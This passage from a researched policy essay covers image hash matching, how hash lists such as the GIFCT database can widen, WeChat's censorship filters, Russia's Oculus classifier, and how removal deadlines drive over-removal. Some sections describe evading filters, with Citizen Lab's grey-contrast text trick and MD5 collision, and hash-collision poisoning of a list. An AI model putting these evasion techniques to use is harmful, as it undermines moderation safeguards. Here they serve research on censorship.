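5. If the count is at or below a threshold, the program reports a match. The platform then blocks the upload, sends it to a reviewer or reports the account, depending on its policy.

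A 4 by 4 grid is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the listed image is a photograph of a bright banner in a dark street, and someone saves a lower-quality copy and adds a small pale logo in the top right corner.

| Row | Listed photograph | Bits | Copy with logo | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 210, 190, 60 | 1110 | 198, 212, 188, 115 | 1111 |
| 2 | 180, 120, 90, 50 | 1100 | 181, 118, 92, 52 | 1100 |
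| 3 | 170, 130, 80, 40 | 1100 | 169, 131, 79, 41 | 1100 |
| 4 | 60, 50, 40, 30 | 0000 | 61, 49, 42, 30 | 0000 |
| Average | 106 | | 110 | |

Fifteen of the sixteen grey values have changed, but the only bit that has changed is the one under the logo. The Hamming distance is 1, so the copy matches with a threshold of 2. An unrelated picture would differ in about eight of the sixteen bits. PhotoDNA and newer programs use better measurements, such as the edges in each part of the picture, and PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, produces 256 bits instead of 64. The comparison works the same way.

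Choosing the threshold is a matter of trial and error. *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* (Hoyt, 2017) described using a 128-bit hash to remove duplicates from a travel site's more than 200,000 photographs. A threshold of 2 caught most of the duplicates, but at 4 or 5 the program began to pair photographs that looked clearly different. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 untenable for the largest platforms. At a billion uploads a day, that rate would flag 100,000 innocent images.

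### What the matcher does not know

The calculation above doesn't depend on the picture showing a banner, and many other pictures with a bright top left corner would produce the same sixteen bits. Ofcom calls perceptual hashing "content agnostic" because it measures how alike two images are without any information about what they depict. If someone adds a protest photograph to a list of abuse images, every platform using the list will look for it as quickly and reliably as for the rest, so whoever controls the list controls which images the platforms remove.

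Possessing the original files may be illegal, so Ofcom warns that it can be impossible for outsiders to find out why an entry is on such a list or whether someone added it by mistake or on purpose. Researchers have also shown that they can alter one image, without much visible change, until its hash matches that of another. Someone could alter a genuine abuse image so that it shares a hash with a chosen news photograph, then submit it to the list. An auditor who opened the submitted file would see an image that belongs there. Ofcom notes a lack of evidence on whether such attacks would work at scale outside the laboratory.

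Farid argues that critics of hash matching overlook an advantage, since people can audit a hash list but nobody can extract a list of banned images from an AI classifier. At the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, independent experts verify each image three times before its hash is added. This answers the critics well where such experts exist and can refuse an entry. In a state like Turkey, whose transport ministry would not release even the number of blocked sites, it is hard to see who would audit the list or publish the result.

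Platforms also use exact hashes and classifiers, and each would require different work from a censor.

| Method | When it reports a match | What gets past it | What a censor has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The two files are identical | Any edited or resaved copy | The file itself |
| Perceptual hash | The two images look alike overall | New pictures, heavily edited copies | One copy of the image |
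| Classifier | The image resembles a category of training examples | Categories with few examples | A definition and many examples |

The most common exact hash is MD5, which turns any file into 32 characters. Farid shows that changing "An" to "an" in a line of text produces a code with no visible relation to the original code. An exact hash almost never blocks the wrong file, but it misses a copy in which even one pixel has changed.

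A classifier is an AI model that can recognize a banned subject in new images. Its errors are harder to predict, and it needs examples to learn from. In March 2019, Facebook's classifiers missed a gunman's livestream of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The company said that it would have needed thousands of similar videos to train them, and that such events are rare.

### The counter-terrorism database

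The best-documented case of a hash list that widened is the one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded. It grew out of the shared database of extremist images that Citron described. Member companies at first ran it as a consortium, but GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had since taken over.

At first the GIFCT database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The gunman who killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019 was not on that list. Fewer than 200 people watched his stream live, but Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. That year GIFCT began to include material from attackers who film or stream their violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda,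 including PDFs. It no longer follows any single government's list.

The additions addressed a real problem. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits the forum's incident system with helping to limit the spread of attackers' videos and manifestos. But the additions also made entries harder to check, because anyone can look up whether a group is on the United Nations list, while deciding whether a video glorifies terrorism takes judgement. Most entries in the database now depend on that judgement.

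At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represent about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), or about six hashes per item. About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour involved. Of these labels, 75.62% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16.02% for graphic violence, 6.29% for recruitment and instruction, and 2.07% for imminent threats. About 13% of the hashes also have a label for a particular attack. The largest group, with 119,764 hashes, comes from a killing that the attackers filmed in Udaipur, India, in 2022. The Christchurch attack is second, with 90,772.

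The American legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warned against "unaccountable content cartels", meaning groups of companies that jointly decide what people may post online. Douek argued that cooperation between platforms can be as bad as the dominance of a single platform, although it can also do good if someone oversees it. If every large platform uses the same list, a mistake on it affects the user on all of them.

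Douek's 2021 slides for the US National Academies made the complaint more specific. Outsiders did not know what was in the database, and glorification, which then made up 72% of it, had no clear definition. People whose posts were removed by mistake had no remedy, and removals applied worldwide, as Citron had also warned. Douek expected the model to spread from terrorism to "influence operations" and asked for safeguards against that expansion. According to the slides, European regulation was also making membership close to compulsory in practice.

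GIFCT's position answers part of this, though it was not written as a reply to Douek. Adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other platforms. A company that finds a match decides what to do under its own rules, and GIFCT says this usually follows human review. Only the forum and member companies that have signed an agreement can use the database, so a government cannot add an entry directly. The breakdown by label is a response to demands for transparency, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* announced further changes for 2025 on the advice of an outside research consortium.

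Remedies for mistaken entries are weaker. GIFCT members can comment on each other's entries, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, and nearly all of it agreed with the entry. All of GIFCT's stated reasons for removing a hash depend on a member company choosing to remove it. A user can appeal to the platform that deleted a post, but the platform may restore the post while the hash stays in the database. Members also delete the original files when their retention periods end, and may or may not then withdraw the hashes.

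A lawsuit in California showed how hard it is for outsiders to prove misuse. Adult performers alleged that Meta employees took bribes to put them on the company's list of dangerous organisations and passed the entries to other platforms through the GIFCT database. According to the complaint, as reported in Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms*, the scheme was meant to help the subscription site OnlyFans against its competitors. In September 2024 the judge ruled for Meta because the performers had not shown that it interfered with their contracts or broke competition law, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024) reported. He also criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping", according to Eslinger (2024), in *Adult Actresses' Blacklist Suit Against Meta Nixed Before Trial*. The allegation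 remains unproven and the performers had no political connection, but a journalist who suspected the same treatment would have the same difficulty proving it.

### Lists that victims fill

A reviewer can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its being shared, so StopNCII, a database for non-consensual intimate imagery, takes its hashes from victims. Victims don't have to send their pictures to a stranger, but whoever submits a hash decides what goes on the list. Farid pointed out that a troll could submit a hash of any image, and proposed that a person check each picture the first time it matches.

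A politician could do the same with an embarrassing but fully clothed photograph. Whether the block would last depends on that check. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, a 2026 British proposal to extend matching to intimate images in search results, distinguishes verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if someone had judged the image to be intimate image abuse when the hash entered the database. CSAM lists generally don't need a category for unverified hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, records more than 3.2 million hashes in its *All-time hash data*, and its staff create a hash only after assessing the image as child sexual abuse.

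### WeChat's political image list

In China, the list of blocked images is openly political. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied image filtering on WeChat, a messaging and social media app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, with more than a billion users. Chinese law makes companies liable for what users post, and companies that fail to control it can lose their licences.

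For Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018), researchers first tested WeChat's Moments, a feed that resembles Facebook's timeline. They posted images from an account registered abroad and checked 60 seconds later whether an account registered in mainland China could see them. Filtered images usually vanished within 5 to 30 seconds. By altering images and recording which versions got through, the researchers worked out that WeChat used two filters. One looked for banned phrases in any text in the picture. The other compared the picture with a blacklist of images, much as perceptual hashing does, and did not rely on a classifier trained to recognise sensitive subjects.

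The text filter converted pictures to grey before reading them, so it could not detect coloured letters on a grey background of the same brightness, though people could still read them. All 150 test images that the researchers made this way got through.

Both filters were too slow for live chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) explains how Tencent got around this. When someone sends an image, the server computes its MD5 hash and checks it against an index of banned files. If the hash matches, WeChat blocks the image. Otherwise, it delivers the image and queues it for the slower filters. The index grows as users send each other pictures, because WeChat adds the hash of any image these filters flag as sensitive and blocks the same file the next time someone sends it.

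The researchers changed the hidden data in a blacklisted file, which left the picture the same but gave the file a new hash. The changed file got through once, but failed when they sent it again seconds later.

To confirm that the index used MD5, Citizen Lab researchers exploited a known weakness in MD5. They added invisible data to two image files so that both had the same hash, which took about five hours of computing on a rented server. One file was a picture commemorating Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in custody in 2017, and the other was Citizen Lab's logo. After the researchers sent the Liu picture, WeChat also blocked the logo, which was not sensitive itself but whose hash was now in the index.

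Entries stay in the index for a long time. Researchers made 33 slightly different versions of each of six banned images, loaded them into the index and resent one version of each image every day for about a month. Only 11 of the 198 versions got through, ten of them from the same image. In May 2019, newly altered copies of the "Tank Man" photograph from the 1989 Tiananmen protests went through in one-to-one chats, so Tencent appeared to have taken the photograph off its blacklist for those chats. The unaltered file was still blocked because its old hash remained in the index.

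WeChat filtered images more heavily where more people would see them. Of 111 politically sensitive images that it still blocked in at least one part of the app in late 2018, it blocked 109 in Moments, 109 in group chats and only 36 in one-to-one chats.

Citizen Lab then tried to find out what else was on the list. WeChat kept banning the test accounts, so the team used Qzone, a Tencent blogging service with similar filters. The team automatically uploaded every image from public WeChat posts that disappeared between October 2018 and April 2019. Qzone filtered 220 of them, or 212 without duplicates. The largest groups were 75 images related to the Chinese government, 60 of news or historical events, 32 of social issues and 25 of protest or dissent. Two dozen concerned one scandal at the Supreme People's Court, and nearly all were copies of a letter allegedly written by a judge who accused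 the chief justice of interfering in a case.

The same filtering also caught an advertisement for firearms, nudity, phishing scams and a photograph of the primatologist Jane Goodall with an infant chimpanzee, so Tencent did not filter ordinary crime and politics separately. A random check suggested that Qzone's filtering is a good guide to WeChat's. Of 29 images still blocked on Qzone, WeChat blocked 24 in Moments and 27 in either Moments or group chats. The sample came entirely from deleted posts, so it can't show what share of the whole blacklist is political.

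Some of the blocking was probably careless. Five blocked images came from one article in Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, that attacked Chinese dissidents abroad. Citizen Lab suspects that Tencent takes images in bulk from posts on sensitive topics, whichever side the post is on. Citizen Lab's later study *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) found that WeChat also analyses pictures and documents sent between accounts registered outside China and uses them to build up the system that censors users in China.

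None of this required advanced technology. MD5 dates from 1992, and text recognition is a standard commercial product. But most governments don't have a company like Tencent, which runs a domestic platform, has access to nearly everyone's messages and has a strong incentive to obey. Turkey's government mostly has to press foreign companies, which keep their own lists. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the company cannot see pictures to hash them, so the matching would have to happen on the user's phone, a method Apple proposed in 2021.

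### Oculus in Russia

Russia's regulator has pursued the third method, a classifier. Its system, Oculus, searches websites, social networks and messengers for banned pictures and video. Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023) reports that the General Radio Frequency Centre, a state body under Roskomnadzor, announced a 57.7 million rouble contract in September 2021. The centre began testing in December 2022 and declared the system in operation on 13 February 2023. Developers were to keep improving it until 2025.

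The Russian state's description of Oculus mixes child protection with politics. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) listed targets including extremism, calls to unauthorised gatherings, disrespect for the authorities, suicide methods and drug production. The last two date from the 2012 child-protection law and the others from later additions. Different agencies handle these categories, but one program now searches for all of them. At the launch, an official source also named "LGBT propaganda", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023).

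Oculus was supposed to check more than 200,000 images a day, at about three seconds each. People had previously checked 106 images and 101 videos a day by hand. The centre's director of digital technologies estimated that the system would need at least 48 servers with graphics processors. These are the developers' plans, and they don't include how often the system is wrong, which matters most for the people affected.

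Leaked documents suggest more political uses than the announcements did. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, said they had broken into the centre's network. They passed on about 1.5 million emails and 200,000 documents, mostly from 2020 to 2022, according to Mediazona's *Inside Russia’s internet monitoring* (2023). The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches Web Crawler for Anti-Putin Memes, Banned Content* (2023) says investigative outlets that studied the files reported that the system could detect protesters, positive depictions of gay and transgender people, and memes mocking Putin. TechRadar's *Russia launches AI monitoring tool Oculus to beef up its censorship machine* adds that the leak contained evidence that the authorities had trained Oculus on unwanted images of the president.

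Other files show staff doing similar work without it. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023), by researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a spreadsheet in which most of the comments contained the phrase "Putin has cancer". Another set contained about 1,700 posts and comments about military mobilisation, most of them on Telegram and VKontakte.

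The leak is good evidence of what the regulator wanted, because officials wrote the documents for each other. It is weaker evidence of what Oculus did after its launch, because the emails end before then. The announcements do not show how many of the system's finds led to a block or a prosecution. To remove a meme that Oculus finds, officials still have to use a register, an order or a request to the platform. But a search that once depended on complaints from "cyber guards" and a few staff can now cover far more material, which makes the broad political grounds in Russian law easier to enforce.

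### Political use of CSAM lists

There is no confirmed case of a hybrid regime putting political images on a CSAM hash list. WeChat's hash list is political, but Tencent built it for censorship in a fully authoritarian state rather than taking over a child-protection list. The counter-terrorism database widened, but companies control it, and its new categories cover violent extremism.

Political use of a hash database would be hard to detect, because a person whose upload fails may never learn which entry it matched. Researchers could adapt Citizen Lab's method by uploading lawful political photographs and seeing whether they are blocked. But a platform that finds a match with a CSAM list may report the account to the authorities, which makes the test dangerous for anyone who lives under the government they suspect. India will be one place to look, because there is an order to build a national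 hash database there.

Turkey's new law could produce a political hash list without anyone tampering with a CSAM list. Platforms will probably comply by hashing whatever the authorities order them to remove under Article 8/A, including news reports and satire. They would then automatically refuse new copies, without a new order or a judge reviewing the copy.

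## Removal deadlines and why they cause over-removal

Turkey's new one-hour limit for urgent orders is among the shortest removal deadlines anywhere, but the European Union has applied the same limit to terrorist content since 2022. Democracies wrote many of the early deadlines, which usually carried a large penalty for missing them and little or none for removing a lawful post. This gives platforms a financial reason to remove posts they have not properly checked.

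### The deadlines compared

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), section 3, 2018 to 2024 | A user's complaint | 24 hours if "manifestly unlawful", otherwise usually 7 days | €50 million, for systematic failures |
| EU, Digital Services Act, article 16, in full effect since 2024 | A notice from anyone | No fixed time; decisions must be "timely" | 6% of worldwide turnover |
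| EU, Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content, article 3 | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | 4% of worldwide turnover, for persistent failure |
| US, Take It Down Act, section 3 | A request from the person shown | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| UK, Online Safety Act 2023, section 10 | A user's report or the platform's own knowledge | No fixed time; "swiftly" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
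| Turkey, Law 7578, urgent orders under Article 8/A | An order passed on by the regulator, BTK | 1 hour for platforms with over 10 million daily users, previously 4 | 3% of worldwide turnover, and slowed traffic |
| India, IT Rules, rule 3(1)(d) | A court order or a written notice from an authorised officer | 3 hours, previously 36 | Loss of safe harbour |
| India, IT Rules, rule 3(2)(b) | A complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them | 2 hours, previously 24 | Loss of safe harbour |

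NetzDG made removal deadlines a model for other countries. Germany's parliament passed it in summer 2017, after companies' voluntary promises on hate speech had fallen short. In a test commissioned by the German government early that year, Facebook deleted only 39% of the criminal content that users reported and Twitter 1%. The law applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany and covered about twenty offences in the criminal code, including incitement to hatred, threats and insult. Some of these take time to judge, so the law let a platform exceed the seven-day deadline if the answer depended on whether a factual claim was true, or if it referred the case to an independent review body.

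The EU's Digital Services Act made most of NetzDG redundant, and Germany repealed nearly all of it in May 2024. The EU law sets no deadline in hours for acting on users' notices, but it requires platforms to decide carefully, give reasons to the person whose post they remove and hear that person's complaint.

The EU kept a one-hour limit for removing terrorist content, but national authorities decide what must be removed and platforms only carry out the orders. An authority normally has to explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. If an order contains an obvious error, the platform can ask for a correction, and the hour starts only when the correction arrives. The regulation also exempts material published for journalism, art, research or education, whereas Turkey's urgent orders have covered news reports.

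In February 2026 the British government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make platforms remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours.

### Why removal is the cheaper mistake

A platform that receives a notice can keep the post or remove it, and either choice may be wrong. Let p be the chance that the post is unlawful, F the cost to the platform of wrongly keeping it and c the cost of wrongly removing it. Keeping the post costs pF on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)c. Removal is therefore cheaper when

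pF > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (c + F).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest chance of illegality at which a company that counts only its own costs will remove a post. In the United States, platforms that break the Take It Down Act face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the removal part of the Act. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in staff time and lost goodwill. At the maximum penalty, the threshold is 50 / (50 + 53,088), or about 0.1%, so the platform saves money on average by removing a post that it is 99.8% sure is lawful.

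That is an upper limit, because most mistakes will never lead to a fine. If the platform expects one wrongly kept post in a hundred to cost it the full penalty, F falls to about $531 and the threshold rises to 8.6%. It still makes sense for the platform to remove any post with a one in ten chance of being unlawful. Removal also harms the person who posted it and the people who would have seen it, but c includes those losses only if they complain loudly or leave the platform.

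Lawmakers often further reduce the risk platforms face for removing lawful posts. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform is not liable for removing a post in good faith if the facts made it look unlawful, even if it later proves to be lawful. Under India's February 2026 amendment, platforms also keep their safe harbour when they take material down under the rules (Gazette of India, 2026).

Review can correct the imbalance because it changes p, the estimated probability that a post is unlawful. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 notices, 100 about unlawful posts and 900 about lawful ones. If F is $1,000 and c is $50, the threshold for removal is 4.8%. Before review, each post has a 10% chance of being unlawful, so the platform removes all 1,000.

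If a careful reviewer who is right 95% of the time checks each post, they clear 855 of the lawful posts and, by mistake, 5 of the unlawful ones. Only 0.6% of the cleared posts are unlawful, well under the threshold, so the platform keeps them up. Wrongful removals drop from 900 to 45. Even if each review costs $10, the platform's total cost falls from $45,000 to $17,250, so it would choose to review the posts if it had time.

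If a short deadline leaves reviewers only a few minutes per post and they are right only 65% of the time, they clear 585 lawful posts and 35 unlawful ones. Unlawful posts then make up 5.6% of those cleared, which is above the threshold. The platform does better by removing even the posts its reviewers thought were lawful, so the money it spends on review is wasted.

| 1,000 notices, 900 about lawful posts | F | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts kept |
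|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Hurried review, 65% accurate | $1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Careful review, 95% accurate | $1,000 | 45 | 5 |
| Careful review, 95% accurate | $10,000 | 900 | 0 |

The last row shows that a high penalty can cause the same over-removal without a short deadline. When F is $10,000, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and even careful review can't bring the risk below that.

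These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If 900 of the 1,000 notices were genuine, removing everything would take down only 100 lawful posts. The share of notices that are genuine therefore matters as much as the deadline, and a law that penalized false notices would protect speech even if the deadline stayed the same.

### What studies of over-removal found

The main studies measure different things, and none varied a deadline while holding the rest of the law constant. They are therefore better evidence that platforms remove lawful posts than of how much a given deadline increases such removals.

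The most recent large study is *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. Its researchers collected about 1.3 million comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023, checked which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess a sample of the deleted ones. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. The rate was highest in Germany, where NetzDG was still in force. That fits the prediction that removal deadlines cause over-removal, but it doesn't establish the cause. Platforms delete many lawful comments under their own rules on spam or abuse, page owners and users also delete comments, and the researchers could not tell who had removed which comments.

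In the first half of 2018, companies left up most of the posts reported under NetzDG, although the formula predicts that they would remove nearly all of them. According to the companies' own reports, Twitter removed or blocked about 11% of 264,818 reported posts, YouTube 27% of 214,827 and Facebook 21% of only 1,704. Regulators could fine companies only for systematic failures, which kept F low for any single post, and companies had a week or more to decide hard cases. Facebook's total was small because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints. The removal rates also don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

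*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined removal requests under American copyright law, which shields platforms that remove material "expeditiously" after a complaint. From more than 108 million requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine, they drew a random sample of about 1,800 and checked each by hand. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% had other features that raised doubts about their validity. The study did not track whether each request led to a removal.

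The closest test of a deadline comes from India. In 2011, when the rules gave online companies 36 hours to act, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed notices to seven of them for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore. Six removed more than the law required. The sample was very small, and Dara had no comparison group under a longer deadline. But he wrote the notices himself and knew they were flawed, so his experiment can show over-removal in a way the larger studies cannot.

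False notices can also take down news articles. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes how a bogus copyright complaint briefly took down an article about a search-marketing firm. No government was involved, and anyone can use this tactic if a platform removes content before checking the complaint.

### The victims' case for speed

Victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, by contrast, complain that platforms do too little. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues created nude images of people who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X from test accounts. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. Within 25 hours X had removed every image reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

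The two groups of pictures were of the same kind but carried different legal risks for X. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice may have to pay damages, whereas X faced almost no penalty for ignoring its own privacy policy. F in the formula was therefore close to zero for the second group, so X left the images up. The experiment is small and covers one company, but it suggests that voluntary promises work less well than a legal duty.

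Images also spread faster than most of these deadlines allow. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on X, and one post got more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before the platform removed it. A 48-hour limit would have made no difference to that post. That case is extreme. Most victims are private people whose images probably circulate among classmates, colleagues or strangers on specialist sites. Who sees the images may matter more to them than how many people do, and a picture that stays up over a weekend can reach everyone at a school.

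One such case led to the American law. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025), in October 2023 classmates used "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs, to turn the social media pictures of two high school students into fake explicit images. The students' families later asked Congress to act.

### The Take It Down Act and whether a narrow category is enough

A deadline limited to intimate images avoids many of the problems described so far. A moderator can see within seconds whether a picture shows a naked person. Few political posts contain nudity, and most genuine notices will concern images that nobody has good reason to publish.

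The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, can send the platform a signed removal request.

1. The signature of that person or their representative.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
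3. A brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual.
4. Contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The duty does not apply to email, internet providers or sites that mainly publish material they have chosen. A newspaper's own website will therefore usually be exempt, but social media posts that share its stories are not.

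Consent is hard to verify, as it is with StopNCII's hashes, because an adult performer's published work may look the same as a private recording. The Act doesn't require the person requesting removal to prove their identity or lack of consent. American copyright law lets the uploader send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly lie in a complaint liable for damages, but the Act's removal section has neither safeguard. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reports critics' objection that platforms may have to consider requests to remove lawful images, while the people who posted them can't challenge a good-faith removal.

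The criminal part of the Act exempts images of adults that are "a matter of public concern", but the removal part does not. In 2019 the Daily Mail published intimate photographs of Katie Hill, then a member of Congress, alongside reports of a relationship with a campaign staff member. Hill sued, and in 2021 a California judge dismissed the case because the pictures concerned her fitness for office. The publication was therefore lawful. If the Act's removal process had existed then, Hill could still have asked every social network to delete copies within 48 hours, and the removal section would have given platforms no public-interest ground for refusing.

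Satire raises the same question. In July 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic AI-generated video of President Donald Trump walking naked through a desert. The Act's definition of a "digital forgery" covers only images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, which should protect an obvious joke. The Act is less clear about which fakes its removal section covers. The Congressional Research Service points out that this section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so a court might exclude AI images or include them even if they don't look real. A moderator working to a deadline would probably remove the clip without resolving that question.

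Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he asked Congress to pass the bill, saying, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", and complained that he was treated worse online than anyone else. The same month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republican commissioners to decide which platforms to pursue. Miers, a law professor, accepts that non-consensual imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

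That description goes further than the text supports, since an official cannot use the Act against an article, a chart or a clothed photograph. The more realistic risk is selective enforcement. If a platform hosts the president's critics, the FTC could investigate it over a few late removals and overlook the same failures elsewhere. Platforms would then have reason to please the agency in matters unrelated to nudity.

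Nothing in the FTC's public actions so far shows this happening. The week before enforcement began on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies of their duties, including Meta, X, TikTok and Reddit. When enforcement began, it opened a website where victims can report platforms. It later warned 12 "nudify" services that appeared to have no removal process, and told them that the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. These are ordinary consumer protection steps, aimed at the companies one would expect.

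The best-known conviction under the Act so far concerns its criminal provisions. James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act allows at most three years for a single offence, so most of the sentence must come from other counts or other laws.

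Abuse of the removal process would be harder to see than abuse by the FTC because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish the requests they receive or to identify the requester to the affected user. Courts may still limit the Act. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, but those laws didn't require platforms to remove content. A challenge to the federal law would probably depend on whether a less restrictive rule could protect victims equally well.

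### India's three-hour rule

India's February 2026 amendment sets its new takedown deadline outside its provisions on deepfakes. Those provisions define "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic artificial images, audio and video, and add duties to label such material. The government nevertheless presented the amendment as a response to deepfakes, and the press largely followed. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) described it as a way to "tighten noose on deepfakes".

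The amendment shortens the deadline from thirty-six hours to three in rule 3(1)(d), an existing rule on court orders and official notices. That rule covers any information that a law prohibits, on grounds that include public order, defamation, decency and the security of the state. The amendment specifies that this information includes synthetic material, and everything the rule already covered remains covered. AI-generated text falls outside the new definition of synthetic material, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but duties on unlawful text still apply. An official notice against a reporter's written account of a riot therefore has the same three-hour limit as one against a fake video of the riot.

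The two-hour rule covers impersonation, including by "artificially morphed images", as well as the nudity and sexual acts it is usually associated with. It already covered impersonation before the amendment. A fake video of a fully clothed minister could qualify if the minister complained. India's shortest removal deadline therefore also applies to content that is harder to judge quickly than intimate images.

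In India, a platform that misses a deadline can lose its safe harbour. Large platforms must also have a compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally prosecuted. The penalty for missing a deadline is therefore hard to estimate and probably larger than any fixed fine. Meta alone restricted more than 28,000 items in India in the first half of 2025, when it still had 36 hours for each, according to PPC Land.

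The government's defence appears in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The ministry argues that AI tools now produce highly realistic fakes that enable fraud, intimate imagery without consent, child abuse material and "misinformation threatening public order and national integrity". In its example of the deadline, a platform told of a deceptive AI video at 11 a.m. must disable it by 2 p.m. The ministry also says the safe harbour clarification should encourage platforms to act early against unlawful synthetic material.

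A three-hour deadline is defensible for a fake video that could start a riot or be used to steal money, and 36 hours was probably too long. But the ministry's reasons concern synthetic media and do not explain why an authentic photograph or a newspaper article needs the same deadline. A rule limited to deceptive fakes would have covered every harm the ministry listed.

A better argument for the general deadline is that a court or an authorised officer has already judged the post. An officer's notice must be in writing and give reasons, and police notices must come from a deputy inspector general or above. If such notices were nearly always correct, p would be close to 1 and the platform's review would add little. The EU relies on similar reasoning for its one-hour orders. But the argument depends on the notices being reliable, and an officer is a poor judge of posts that criticise their own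 government. Three hours also leaves almost no time to ask a court to suspend a bad notice before the platform must remove the post.

The amendment also requires platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India to use automated tools to find rape and child abuse imagery, along with exact copies of anything they have removed under rule 3(1)(d). Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. Since rule 3(1)(d) covers official notices of every kind, a single notice against a political cartoon can lead a platform to search for identical copies of it with the same system it uses for child abuse images.

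## India's request portal and its use against political speech

Indian officials who want a post removed within the three-hour limit now send their notices through Sahyog, a Ministry of Home Affairs portal. The government bases the portal on Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which parliament wrote as a condition of safe harbour rather than as a power to remove posts. Section 69A already gave the central government that power, but it requires a procedure that officials can skip by using the portal.

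### Two legal routes

Section 69A lets the central government block content to protect India's sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these. Rules from 2009 set out the steps, none of which involves a judge. A ministry or state government asks the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) for a block, and a committee of civil servants examines the request. MeitY has to give the author or the platform at least 48 hours to respond, and then its most senior civil servant approves or rejects the block. In an emergency, MeitY can block the content first and put the case to the committee within 48 hours.

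Authors rarely benefit from this procedure. Because the rule mentions the author *or* the platform, officials can treat it as satisfied once they have told the platform. Another rule keeps requests and orders confidential. The lawyer Apar Gupta writes in *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India’s Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (2026) that officials often withhold orders even from affected people who ask for them. In March 2026, X told several users only that it was "unable to provide additional information due to legal restrictions", according to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026).

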